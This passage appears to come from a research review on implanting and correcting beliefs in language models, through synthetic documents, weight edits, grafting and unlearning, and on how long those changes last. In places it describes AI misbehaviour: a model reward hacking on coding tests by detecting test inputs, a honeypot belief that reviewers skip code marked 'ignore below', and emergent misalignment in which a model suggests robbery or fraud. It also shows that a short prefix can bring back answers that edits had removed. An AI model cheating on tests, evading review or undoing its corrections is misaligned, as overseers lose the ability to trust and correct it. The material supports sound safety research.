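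An *adversarial truth probe* is a stricter test. Its training examples include implanted facts with their correct labels, so it can learn any direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. Slocum and colleagues ran this test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, implanting 20 false and 20 true facts together. They included the true facts to stop the probe from succeeding just by recognising synthetic training data. They then added 20 subjects with no implanted facts, trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one.

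These probes correctly labelled most of the implanted false facts as false, but they missed all the SDF facts about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. The misses on later events are unsurprising, because the model had never read anything that would mark those events as false. SDF's success with earlier events is more impressive, because the model's training data contradicted those claims. But some of them were obscure, such as the extinction of a small language in Malaysia, and a model with 8 billion parameters may not have known the truth beforehand. When the researchers left out the implanted true facts, the probes caught more of the false claims about events before the cutoff, though two still looked largely true.

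An adversarial probe's ability to pick out a false fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The researchers broke one probe's direction down with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many simpler features. Some features were about false statements or impossible "what if" scenarios, but others were about how normal or conventional something is. The synthetic documents used words like "surprising" and "unexpected" far more than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have been detecting the documents' style. That style also affected the models' answers. When the researchers asked a model whether it had any surprising beliefs, it often named the implanted fact.

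### A model that uses a law and then rejects it

Slocum and colleagues also implanted the inverse cube law of gravity, under which doubling the distance between two objects divides the force by 8 instead of 4. As in Wang and colleagues' study, the SDF model used this law to solve physics problems. But when it had to critique a passage stating the law, it identified the law as false.

The wording of the critique test is part of the explanation. A physics problem requires the model to supply a formula, and training has led it to produce the inverse cube formula. In the critique test, the prompt includes that formula and states that something in the text is wrong, so anything the model has retained about the real law points to the formula as the error. Telling the model that a different model had written the passage sometimes further improved its ability to find the error. But the wording can't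 explain everything, because SDF models also did badly on egregious facts when they compared the true and false accounts without being told which was wrong.

Another possibility is that the model is playing a kind of role when it solves the problems. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that SDF does not rule this out, and that checking whether the training worked is about as hard as finding out what a model believes about anything else. It also suggests that whether a belief changes with context depends mostly on its content, not on how the model acquired it. Slocum and colleagues' results fit this, since the same training produced a stable belief about Kansas and an unstable one about gravity.

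The simplest account is that the model has both laws and uses whichever the question brings up. Models can be inconsistent in the same way without any extra training, as when they copied wrong solutions to logic puzzles from the prompt and then rejected them on checking. A yes-or-no score can't show how much of the old belief is left. *Knowingly Wrong* uses a graded measure that might:

surviving belief in the true fact = (average probe score of true statements − average probe score of implanted false statements) / spread of scores on unrelated statements

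A value well above zero means the true fact still outranks the implanted false one inside the model, while a value near or below zero means the false fact has replaced it. As with any ordinary probe, the reading may change with the context.

Stating an absurd claim outright may also lead the model to check it. When Slocum and colleagues gave SDF models a system prompt asserting the same false fact, belief rose a little for subtle facts and events before the cutoff but fell significantly for egregious falsehoods. Adding a prompt to SDF can therefore work less well than SDF alone.

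More varied training text does help with such claims. One example is the claim from the honeypot experiment that reviewers skip code marked "ignore below". The SDF model gave the false answer to 80% of direct questions about it after training on 40,000 different documents, but only 50% after the same amount of training on 2,000 repeated documents. More plausible claims needed far less variety.

A developer can partly predict which facts will be difficult to implant. Before training, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the false answer on multiple-choice questions, which explained around 60% of the variation in success between facts on most tests. Asking the model to rate a fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 was much less informative. Since success depends on how plausible a claim is to the model, a true correction would probably be hard to implant too if the model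 gave it a very low probability.

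## Whether a correction reaches the right beliefs and stops there

Slocum and colleagues mostly tested whether an implanted fact reached the answers it should affect. A correction must also leave other answers alone, and the two requirements can conflict. Weight edits spread to facts that share the edited weights, and steering spreads to similar concepts, whether or not the changes follow logically. Applying either method more strongly may update more of the correction's consequences, but also change more answers that should stay the same. For example, a stronger version of the edit that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome might also change where the model places the Louvre.

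The useful experiments check whether a model accepts the consequences of a new belief and whether the same model's unrelated beliefs stay unchanged (locality), because either requirement is easy to meet alone. A model that agreed with every statement would accept all the consequences, and a model that hadn't changed would pass every locality test.

### Related and unrelated beliefs

One researcher did this in an online study of Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The researcher trained copies of each model on 40,000 to 80,000 synthetic documents about one of three false claims: that cake batter needs frozen butter, that astronomers discovered a dwarf planet called MakeMake II in 2024, or that the answers to sums depend on where you do them. For each claim, the researcher wrote 20 statements that the claim makes more likely, 20 negations of such statements and 20 unrelated controls.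 For example, a new dwarf planet makes it more likely that schools updated their science curricula in 2025, but has no bearing on whether sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins.

A truth probe then gave each statement a probability of being true, before and after training. These are the average changes:

| Claim | Model | The claim itself | Related statements | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
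| Frozen butter | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Frozen butter | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Arithmetic | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

In the smaller model, related statements became more probable for all three claims, but the probabilities of the controls changed too. In the larger model, the controls mostly stayed the same, but only the arithmetic claim clearly spread to related statements.

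Some of the smaller model's spread may come from a general tendency to rate statements as more probable. Its average probability for plainly false statements, such as that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*, rose from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18. This tendency can't explain why the negations of the arithmetic claim's consequences became less probable, so part of the spread was probably genuine. The larger model was damaged in a different way, with its average probability for plainly true statements falling from 0.90 to between 0.70 and 0.83.

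The researcher attributes this damage to the false content, because training on ordinary dialogue left the averages almost unchanged. But training on correct mathematical reasoning narrowed the gap between true and false statements from 0.88 to 0.75, while training on the false claims narrowed it to between 0.67 and 0.78. Unfamiliar text may therefore be enough to cause the damage. The groups of statements were also small, and probe readings don't show what the models would have said.

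### How far opinions spread

If training mainly changes closely related beliefs, its effects should be weaker on less related questions. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) reports some evidence of this in models trained on liberal or conservative conversations, with smaller shifts on questions that were less directly political. But the training still affected a practical task that measured gender bias, so weak effects on distant questions don't guarantee that behaviour stays the same.

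*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* also covers models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The training changed the models' sentiment on directly related questions but not on loosely related ones, and it didn't change their behaviour in practical tasks, so the effect was selective but narrow. The lack of behavioural change seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that trained models use implanted facts in practical work, though the tasks may explain the difference. A model needs an oven temperature to write a recipe, but facts about factory farming don't determine what it should do unless it also gives them weight.

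Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found that opinions could spread much further. They finetuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions, answered in dry academic prose from either a right-wing or left-wing standpoint. The models' views moved in the same political direction on criminal justice, the environment and even holiday planning. Their answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. Models trained on right-wing answers also became more likely to choose a right turn over a left one.

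None of this follows from a view about taxation. But many of these opinions go together in people, and the model may have inferred what sort of person would give the economics answers. If so, the change spread through associations in the training text rather than logical connections. Tone can have a similar effect. When Graham and colleagues rewrote accurate food-safety answers in the voice of a wellness magazine, the trained model became more credulous about health, history and the weather. Even the control questions moved, by 0.27 compared with 0.49 for health.

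Putting five of the economics examples in the prompt moved answers about economics nearly as far as finetuning did, but moved answers on other subjects much less. Mixing the training data half and half with ordinary assistant conversations also reduced the spread to other subjects. The left-wing model kept about half its shift and still differed from the original in all ten other political categories, while the right-wing model differed in only two. Average shifts were smaller in Gemma-3 12B, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left, compared with 0.19 and 0.17 in GPT-4.1.

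Fine-tuning sometimes changes a model's other beliefs without moving them in a clear direction. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one model to prefer coastal teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political beliefs moved well away from the original model's, but they were usually similar to each other and had no clear liberal or conservative lean. This change looks more like a side effect of training than an inference from the team preferences.

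### Losing track of what is real

Training a model on one false fact can make it more likely to treat invented things as real. Sutradhar and Roger tested this with 24 invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, and 24 real things of the same types, such as olivine. They asked the model whether each was real or fictional, started its answer with "It is", and measured how probable "real" was as the next word compared with "fictional". The separation is the average of this measure for the real things minus the average for the invented ones.

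| Model | Real things | Invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained to believe its prompt | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The middle row is an average over 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a different fact. These models didn't start to doubt real things. They also did fairly well on famous fiction such as Hogwarts, where the separation fell only from 0.992 to 0.925. Their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the damage.

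In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents describing an AI system with an unusual habit, such as promoting itself. After training, the probability Qwen3-14B assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%. For the Tyrell Corporation, the company in *Blade Runner*, it rose from 3% to 53%. They call this problem *reality drift*.

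Nutter and colleagues suspect that the documents interfere with post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. To avoid this, they train a copy of the model from before post-training and transfer the resulting change in weights to the finished chatbot, which they call grafting:

grafted weights = chatbot weights + (early weights after document training − early weights before it)

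In Qwen3-14B, the separation between real and made-up things was originally 87.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. It fell to 31.4 after ordinary document training and to 69.7 after grafting. The team also trained OLMo-3-32B at several stages of its development and applied each weight change to the final chatbot. The chatbot's separation was originally 72.1. It fell to 69.5 with the change learned before post-training and to between 41.8 and 48.7 with changes learned later, which supports the team's explanation. However, the grafted model showed the intended habit less strongly, scoring 42.4 out of 100, compared with 57.0 after ordinary training.

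It is less clear whether these models become gullible or doubtful. When Nutter and colleagues used truth probes on Qwen3-14B, the separation narrowed again, but mainly because the probes scored real things as less real. The probing study found the same difference between its two model sizes. A developer who measures only gullibility or only doubt could easily miss the problem.

Reality drift doesn't seem to be an inevitable result of teaching a model something new. In another experiment, Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on the documents before running a short post-training of their own, with 200,000 examples. The resulting model rated made-up things only 5 points more likely to be real than a control model did. But it showed less of the intended concern for animal welfare, scoring 46, compared with 66 for the ordinarily trained model and 29 for the control.

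### Bringing up the fact unprompted

Slocum and colleagues added the tag and the web pages to their training data to keep models from mentioning an implanted fact in unrelated conversations. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, describe the tag as a trigger. In their account, the model learns to mention the fact after the tag, which users' messages don't contain.

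The tag also reduces reality drift. In Nutter and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the average probability that the trained models gave to made-up things being real from 58.8% to 27.7%. But it also cut the intended behaviour by 12.8 points, the same trade-off that led Apollo Research, where Højmark and Scheurer work, to drop it. According to Højmark and Scheurer, Slocum and colleagues found that leaving out the web pages could make the implanted fact easier to recognise as false.

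A higher learning rate can make training less selective without strengthening the intended belief. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to believe facts in a tagged part of its prompt, and compared three learning rates, which set the size of each gradient step. With the fact in the tag, all three rates produced the same level of belief within 64 steps. With no tag, the two higher rates still made the model believe the false facts, while the lowest left its belief in them at the original level.

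### What weight edits disturb

Weight edits change far fewer parameters than document training does, but they aren't reliably selective either. In Huang and colleagues' test of five editors on GPT-J, the model got 62.5% of an edit's consequences right, but the edits also turned 64.7% of its answers about nearby facts that should have stayed the same from right to wrong. *AlphaEdit* did the most damage (71.2%), perhaps because its protective constraint didn't cover these facts. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts, got the most consequences right (68.2%) and did the least damage (54.5%), so spreading an edit further doesn't always damage more nearby facts.

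Many edits together can also harm a model's general abilities, as Gu and colleagues reported in 2024. More recent editors have at least prevented the worst collapse. Huang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in sequence to Llama-3-8B, along with edits to related facts, and got these results:

| Editor | Edited facts | Neighbouring facts | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 61.5% | 45.4% | 426 |
| MEMIT | 62.6% | 47.4% | 422 |
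| *AlphaEdit* | 97.8% | 65.6% | 616 |
| JNO | 97.9% | 76.6% | 629 |

The percentages come from comparing two possible answers, so the scores for ROME and MEMIT are not far from guessing. Fluency falls when a model's text becomes repetitive, but it can stay high even if the model has become worse at reasoning or following instructions.

A developer could avoid some of the damage by predicting where it will occur. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, do this by measuring how much the model's representations of two facts overlap:

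CLaRE(i, j) = cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)

Here hᵢ is the activation for fact i at the last token of its subject, in the last layer where causal tracing locates facts. A score near 1 means the two activations point in almost the same direction, so an edit to one fact is likely to disturb the other, even if one is about politics and the other about music. Computing the score doesn't require editing the model.

Baser and colleagues tested the score with five editors on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B. For each model they took 1,000 pairs, each made up of an edited fact and another fact, and measured how much the edit changed the model's output for the other fact. The rank correlation between overlap and the size of this change was between 0.70 and 0.92. Qin and colleagues' gradient similarity had a correlation between 0.31 and 0.69 and took 2.7 times as long to compute.

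These correlations may be higher than a developer would see in practice, because Baser and colleagues chose pairs to cover a wide range of disturbances. The score predicts the size of a change but not whether the change is wanted, so someone has to decide which of the overlapping facts follow from the edit and which to protect. A developer could still use the score to narrow the search for facts that an editor like *AlphaEdit* must preserve.

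### Whether any method has managed both

JNO is the best of these weight editors on both requirements. On popular subjects in Llama-3-8B, it spread edits furthest. It also scored 72.4% on the subject's other facts and 63.8% on keeping existing answers when an edit adds a new one, while MEMIT scored 43.5% and 37.6%. When Huang and colleagues removed the part of JNO that limits changes near protected facts, JNO's two scores fell by 16 and 19 points, but the spread to consequences hardly changed. This suggests that a developer can improve selectivity without giving up much reach. JNO still failed on more than a quarter of the subject's other facts, and it had a list of consequences to work from.

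Grafting is more promising for beliefs that should last beyond one conversation. Nutter and colleagues used it to implant five false claims in Qwen3-14B:

| Version | Belief in the claims | General abilities | Separation of real and made-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 |
| Ordinary document training | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| Ordinary training, stopped earlier | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 |
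| Grafting | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 |

Stopping ordinary training early, when belief was about as strong as with grafting, didn't prevent the damage. So grafting's advantage isn't just a result of weaker belief. But the belief score comes from open-ended questions and doesn't establish that grafted claims reach distant consequences as well as claims learned through ordinary document training do.

The model that Sutradhar and Roger trained to believe its prompt did fairly well on both requirements. But the new fact has to stay in the prompt, and the model often abandoned the fact when a user objected.

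No method has yet been shown to spread a belief both widely and selectively when the model holds it without a prompt. Running Slocum and colleagues' tests of consequences on grafted models, alongside the test of real and invented things, would show whether grafting can do this.

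## Whether a correction lasts

A correction that spreads to the right beliefs can still disappear if the text that made it is no longer in the context, the developer switches off the steering, later training overwrites it, or the model drops it when given contrary evidence.

Prompting and steering don't change the weights, so the old belief returns once the prompt or the added direction is removed. A memory feature can put a correction back into each new conversation, but there is hardly any evidence on how well this works over long periods, or on how well corrections last in very long conversations. A correction might also weaken while it is still in the context. Nguyen and colleagues found that contradictory information has less influence in the middle of a prompt, and Kawada and Kellis found that later messages have more influence.

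Contrary evidence can overturn a correction made by any method. Sutradhar and Roger found that push-back often overturns beliefs from the prompt, and a detailed search result can overturn even document-trained beliefs that survive debate and self-scrutiny. If the correction is in the weights, it is lost only for that conversation, because the next one starts from the same weights. Later training can remove the correction permanently.

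### Finetuning after an edit

Developers often finetune a model for a particular job after correcting its facts. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects weight edits in 254 combinations of model, editor, number of edits and type of finetuning. They edited facts with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, then finetuned the models on unrelated material, mostly commonsense reasoning questions. They used full finetuning, which changes every weight, on some models and LoRA or its variant DoRA on others.

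These are the success rates for 1,000 edits from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. An edit counts as successful only if the new answer is the model's first choice.

| Model | Editor | Before finetuning | After LoRA | After full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J | *AlphaEdit* | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
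| GPT-2 XL | *AlphaEdit* | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | *AlphaEdit* | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

*AlphaEdit*'s success rate on Llama 2 fell from 93% to 50% after LoRA and to 24% after full finetuning. After full finetuning, however, nearly all of GPT-J's edits remained, and MEMIT's success rate on GPT-2 XL rose by three points. LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full finetuning but removed more of GPT-J's edits, so changing more of the model doesn't reliably remove more edits. Cheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-J's edits last because its MLP matrices are larger, but that doesn't explain why LoRA removed more of them than full finetuning did.

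Finetuning reduced the success rate of edits by 16% in GPT-J, 40% in Llama 2 and 41% in GPT-2 XL, averaged over MEMIT and *AlphaEdit* and over batches of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 edits. Full finetuning reduced it by 38% on average, and LoRA and DoRA by just under 30% each. Edits made in large batches were generally more fragile. On GPT-J, LoRA lowered the success rate by 15 points for 100 *AlphaEdit* edits and by 40 points for 10,000. MEND's edits were weaker before finetuning, and batches of 1,000 lost about 18 points after DoRA in all four models tested, including Llama 3.1 8B. Finetuning on HotpotQA, a set of fact-heavy multi-hop questions, usually removed more edits than finetuning on commonsense questions.

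An average success rate can hide changes in both directions, so Cheng and colleagues also count losses edit by edit:

edit flip ratio = (edits that worked before finetuning and failed after it) / (edits that worked before finetuning)

Some edits take effect only after finetuning. One edit was meant to change the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model answered "United States" at first, and "English" only after finetuning. Cheng and colleagues think that edits in the same batch can block each other, and that finetuning removed whichever edit was blocking this one.

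On GPT-J, the edit flip ratio reached 25.3% for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits after LoRA finetuning. But the ratios don't fit the success rates well. For 10,000 MEMIT edits from Meng and colleagues' set of false statements, the ratio was 22.4%, yet success fell by only 4.8 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues attribute such gaps to failed edits that began to work after finetuning. However, 99.1% of these edits worked before finetuning, so fewer than 1% could have started working afterwards. The two measures probably score success differently, so the ratios are best compared only with each other.

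### Why edits are fragile

Cheng and colleagues suspect that *AlphaEdit*'s edits are easy to overwrite because it confines them to directions that the protected knowledge doesn't use. Finetuning can overwrite those directions freely because doing so doesn't affect the answers that the training measures.

Cheng and colleagues' explanation is plausible but incomplete, and they didn't test it directly. If a direction had no effect on the training loss, it would get no gradient, so the loss wouldn't drive any change in the weights along it. Perhaps some of these directions do affect the loss on the finetuning texts, or changes in earlier layers alter the key that should trigger the edit.

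Finetuning moved the model's activations much further than editing did, across more layers and in a direction nearly perpendicular to the edit's. The edits that finetuning erased had changed the activations less than the edits that survived. Finetuning therefore seems to erase an edit more by making larger changes in another direction than by reversing it.

If an edit sits in a few layers, a developer might protect it by leaving those layers out of the finetuning. Cheng and colleagues report that this erases more edits than finetuning every layer, but the figures in their main results suggest that it helps a little. For *AlphaEdit* edits to Llama 2, they give the success rate after finetuning every layer as 98.0% for 100 edits and 90.6% for 1,000. Those are exactly the figures that their main results give for GPT-2 XL after DoRA. For Llama 2, the main results give 61 to 66% for 100 edits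 and 52 to 57% for 1,000 after LoRA or DoRA. Both are lower than the 72.0% and 60.3% they report after finetuning only the unedited layers.

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found a clearer benefit from freezing layers. They edited an early layer of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and then finetuned only the layers after the 40th. The edited facts lasted as well as facts from the model's original training. But freezing most of the model also limits what it can learn from finetuning.

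### Edited facts and original knowledge

Without such protection, edited facts usually did worse. Wen and Zhang chose facts that a model knew with some confidence, changed 50 of them and kept 100 others for comparison. They removed any finetuning text that shared key words with these facts, so that it could neither contradict an edit nor reinforce an original fact. These are the results for Llama 3 8B after finetuning on instructions and answers:

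| Editing method | Edited facts retained | Original facts retained |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Finetuning of one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

Finetuning erased more of the edits made by MALMEN, an editor of the same type as MEND, than of the model's original knowledge. All the edits worked at first, but only 81.5% still worked after finetuning, which hardly affected the original facts. The edits look as durable as original knowledge only if the loss of original facts during editing is counted too, and that was most of their loss.

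A model's confidence in an edit doesn't show how long the edit will last. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised the probability of the new answers above 99%, compared with around 60% for the original facts, yet the original facts lasted better through later finetuning. How well the edits lasted also depended on the finetuning data. ROME's edits lasted poorly after finetuning on web pages, film reviews or instructions, but they lasted better than any other method's after finetuning on short factual statements in the same form as the edits.

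When an edit fades, the original answer often doesn't come back. Wen and Zhang edited GPT-2 XL to say that Apple developed Windows Mobile 6.5, then trained it on web pages. These were its most likely next words:

| Stage | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Microsoft (25.8%) | Nokia (20.1%) | the (10.7%) |
| After the edit | Apple (99.2%) | Nokia (0.4%) | Google (0.1%) |
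| After 0.8 passes through the web pages | Intel (18.3%) | Apple (12.6%) | IBM (5.6%) |
| After two passes | Intel (24.7%) | Nokia (14.7%) | Google (8%) |

Across all 50 ROME edits, the original answer stayed improbable, and other words of the same type replaced the edited answer. Cheng and colleagues saw similar cases. They edited a model to say that the engraver Laurent Cars worked in Philadelphia instead of Paris, and after finetuning it answered "London". They think models tend to fall back on common words, which would also explain why edits that made the answer a common word, such as "English" or "piano", often survived. These are selected examples, and at least one of their erased edits did return to the original answer. But a developer who checks only for the old error could easily miss a new one.

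### Beliefs learned from documents

Wen and Zhang suggest that original knowledge lasts because the model learned it from many differently worded texts and stores it across many layers. Synthetic document finetuning also uses varied texts, so the beliefs it produces should last longer than edited ones. Nobody seems to have checked this by repeating Cheng and colleagues' experiment on document-trained models. *Shallow Beliefs* applied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, after document training, but its main result is about how the documents affected what the model learned next.

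Older evidence is fairly encouraging. Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, added outlandish paragraphs to the finetuning data of Google's PaLM-8B, then continued the training without them. After training on 200 versions of a paragraph, the model could still predict its surprising keywords 10,000 training steps later. Even after only ten versions, it could still predict some of them. Paragraphs that contradicted common knowledge lasted longer than unremarkable ones with the same keywords. If this holds for corrections, one that overturns a firm belief might outlast one that adds a minor detail. However, Sun and colleagues used only five such paragraphs, and each training step contained two examples. A model can also predict a keyword in a familiar paragraph without believing the claim.

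Developers may also want to reverse a document-trained belief on purpose. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024), in *RESTOR*, had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages with false facts about 50 famous people, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. Training on one version of these passages lowered Llama-3 8B's accuracy on the true facts from 65.8% to 45.7%. They then tried three methods of unlearning, which is training that aims to remove particular information. The methods used the false passages and some general web text, but no documents with the correct facts. For facts that the false passages had overturned, the results were:

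| Unlearning method | Correct answer returned | New wrong answer | False answer remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% |
| KL divergence | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% |

Gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability of the false passages without limit. For each token in them, NPO instead minimises

(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

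where p is the token's current probability, p₀ is its probability before unlearning and β is a constant. As p approaches zero, this expression flattens out and the pressure to lower p further fades. This may be why NPO did less damage elsewhere. Among facts that the model still had right before unlearning, NPO made 3.7% wrong and gradient ascent 32.1%.

Recovery was most common for types of fact the model had originally known well, such as citizenship, and rare for causes of death and awards. A misconception a model held weakly might therefore be less likely to return than the well-known truths researchers usually overwrite. Heavier damage was also harder to undo. In another test, Rezaei and colleagues put the names of five of the famous people into Wikipedia passages about other people. Training on these passages cut accuracy on the five from 67.3% to 30.9%, and no method raised it above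 32.4%.

Le-Cascarino's *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal* also studied the reversal of a belief that a model had learned from training documents, but it is weak evidence because it was a student project with 34 questions.

### Whether the old belief remains in the weights

NPO brought back correct answers without any correct documents to learn them from, so the false passages must have covered up many of the old facts without removing them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn sets of facts, such as the years of historical events, then retrained it on four fifths of each set and tested it on the rest. Knowing the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so whatever the model recovered had to come from its weights. They measured

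recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method that left the model's other knowledge largely intact. One method trained the model on wrong answers, much as researchers do to implant a falsehood. For invented birthdays that the model had learned in an extra round of finetuning, the rate was below 35% with two of the three methods, including training on wrong answers. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that a belief from pretraining is harder to remove than one a developer added later. That would make corrections less likely to last, because they usually set a recent belief against an old one.

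Later work found a similar difference in how quickly models relearn. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a model that had unlearned a subject through RMU, a method that disrupts the activations for unwanted material. The model regained the subject within 50 finetuning steps, while a model trained from the start without the relevant data took 350. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) avoids reusing the old weights by training a new, randomly initialised model to imitate the unlearned one.

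Weight edits also seem to leave the old answer in place. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reversed over 70% of edits by masking a small part of the edited weights, using a mask trained on other edits. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) recovered old answers without changing the weights. They trained a prefix of 16 artificial tokens to bring back the original answers to 1,000 edited facts, then put it in front of questions about 1,000 other edited facts. Across three models and five editors, the original answer returned for 80% of the second set on average, and for 85% with *AlphaEdit* on Llama 3 8B. A prefix of ordinary text tokens, which anyone could type into a chat window, recovered 49%.

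This is partly because the prefix changes the key that triggers an edit. In models edited with MEMIT, the prefix reduced the size of the edit's contribution by 64 to 87%. But the reduction was similar for facts that didn't come back, so something else must matter too. The prefix also raised average recall in unedited models from 35.8% to 55.1%, which suggests that it partly helps a model retrieve facts in general. Baser and colleagues caution that recovering an old answer doesn't prove that the original knowledge is intact in any part of the model.

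Wen and Zhang concluded that ROME is good at erasing the old fact, because ordinary finetuning rarely brought it back. The prefix results make that doubtful, although Baser and colleagues tested MEMIT and other editors, not ROME. Ordinary finetuning may weaken an edit without making the old answer easy to retrieve, whereas researchers train a mask or prefix specifically to retrieve it.

An old belief can return without anyone trying to recover it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that erased knowledge could re-emerge when a network was trained on unrelated material. The weights consistently moved parallel to the path they had taken during erasure, so random drift is a poor explanation for its return.

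*Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) removed a fact about the Eiffel Tower from Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, and then removed two other facts. The first removal lowered the probability of the tower fact from about 95% to about 0.01%. After the other two removals, it rose to about 0.8% (the negative log-probability fell from 8.91 to 4.85), so the fact was still mostly hidden. But a developer who had checked the first removal would have had no obvious reason to check it again, because neither of the later edits targeted the tower. The paper therefore recommends repeating the check after every later edit.

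## Whether correction works on misaligned beliefs

Most of the corrections so far concerned facts, such as where a tower stands or how hot an oven should be. Developers worry more about models that cheat, deceive their users or resist shutdown. When a false belief about the world causes such behaviour, the evidence on factual corrections applies directly. But the cause can also be a value or a habit, and that evidence is a much weaker guide to correcting those.

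### Four possible causes of the same behaviour

Suppose a coding model cheats on tests, for example by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Its developer might have to correct any of these:

| What needs correcting | Example | Do the experiments on facts apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A belief about the world | The tests contain errors, so no honest solution can pass | Yes |
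| A belief about the model's own situation | Nobody will read this code | Mostly, since the belief is still true or false |
| An evaluative belief | Cheating on tests is acceptable | Weakly |
| A disposition | The model tends to cheat, whatever it says about cheating | Hardly at all |

A few earlier experiments involved a model's beliefs about itself. For example, training on Hu and colleagues' documents about Claude's supposed reward hacking changed how often the model reward hacked. The evidence on evaluative beliefs is thinner. The documents about factory farming changed models' statements but not their behavior. A disposition may not involve a claim, so a developer may have nothing to refute.

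These causes are hard to tell apart from a model's behavior, and the wrong correction could make things worse. If a model believes cheating is acceptable, teaching it that people do read its code could lead it to hide its cheating better.

### Bad behaviour that spreads through a persona

Misbehaviour can spread much further than facts usually do. In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o to answer 6,000 coding requests with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained only on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank or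 starting a Ponzi scheme.

The OpenAI team attributes this spread to the many personas a model learns from its pretraining text, some of which are nasty. Training on bad advice makes the model more likely to act like a persona that gives bad advice, and that persona does other bad things too. The spread isn't a logical ripple effect, because bad advice about cars doesn't imply anything about banks. Personas may also explain why a model's views on criminal justice moved along with its views on tax in Graham and colleagues' economics experiment.

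To test this, the team used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They found the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after the bad training, then steered the model with each. The most effective feature is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Some reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers mentioned a persona, such as a "bad boy", in their written reasoning.

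The result extends beyond OpenAI's models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered single features in four open models. Steering raised misalignment to as much as 62% in well-behaved models and lowered it to near the original rate in misaligned ones. The web documents they found associated with these features included recurring stories about villains and domination.

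Good behaviour can spread in the same way. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took the model trained on insecure code and finetuned it on just 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. The same amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5%.

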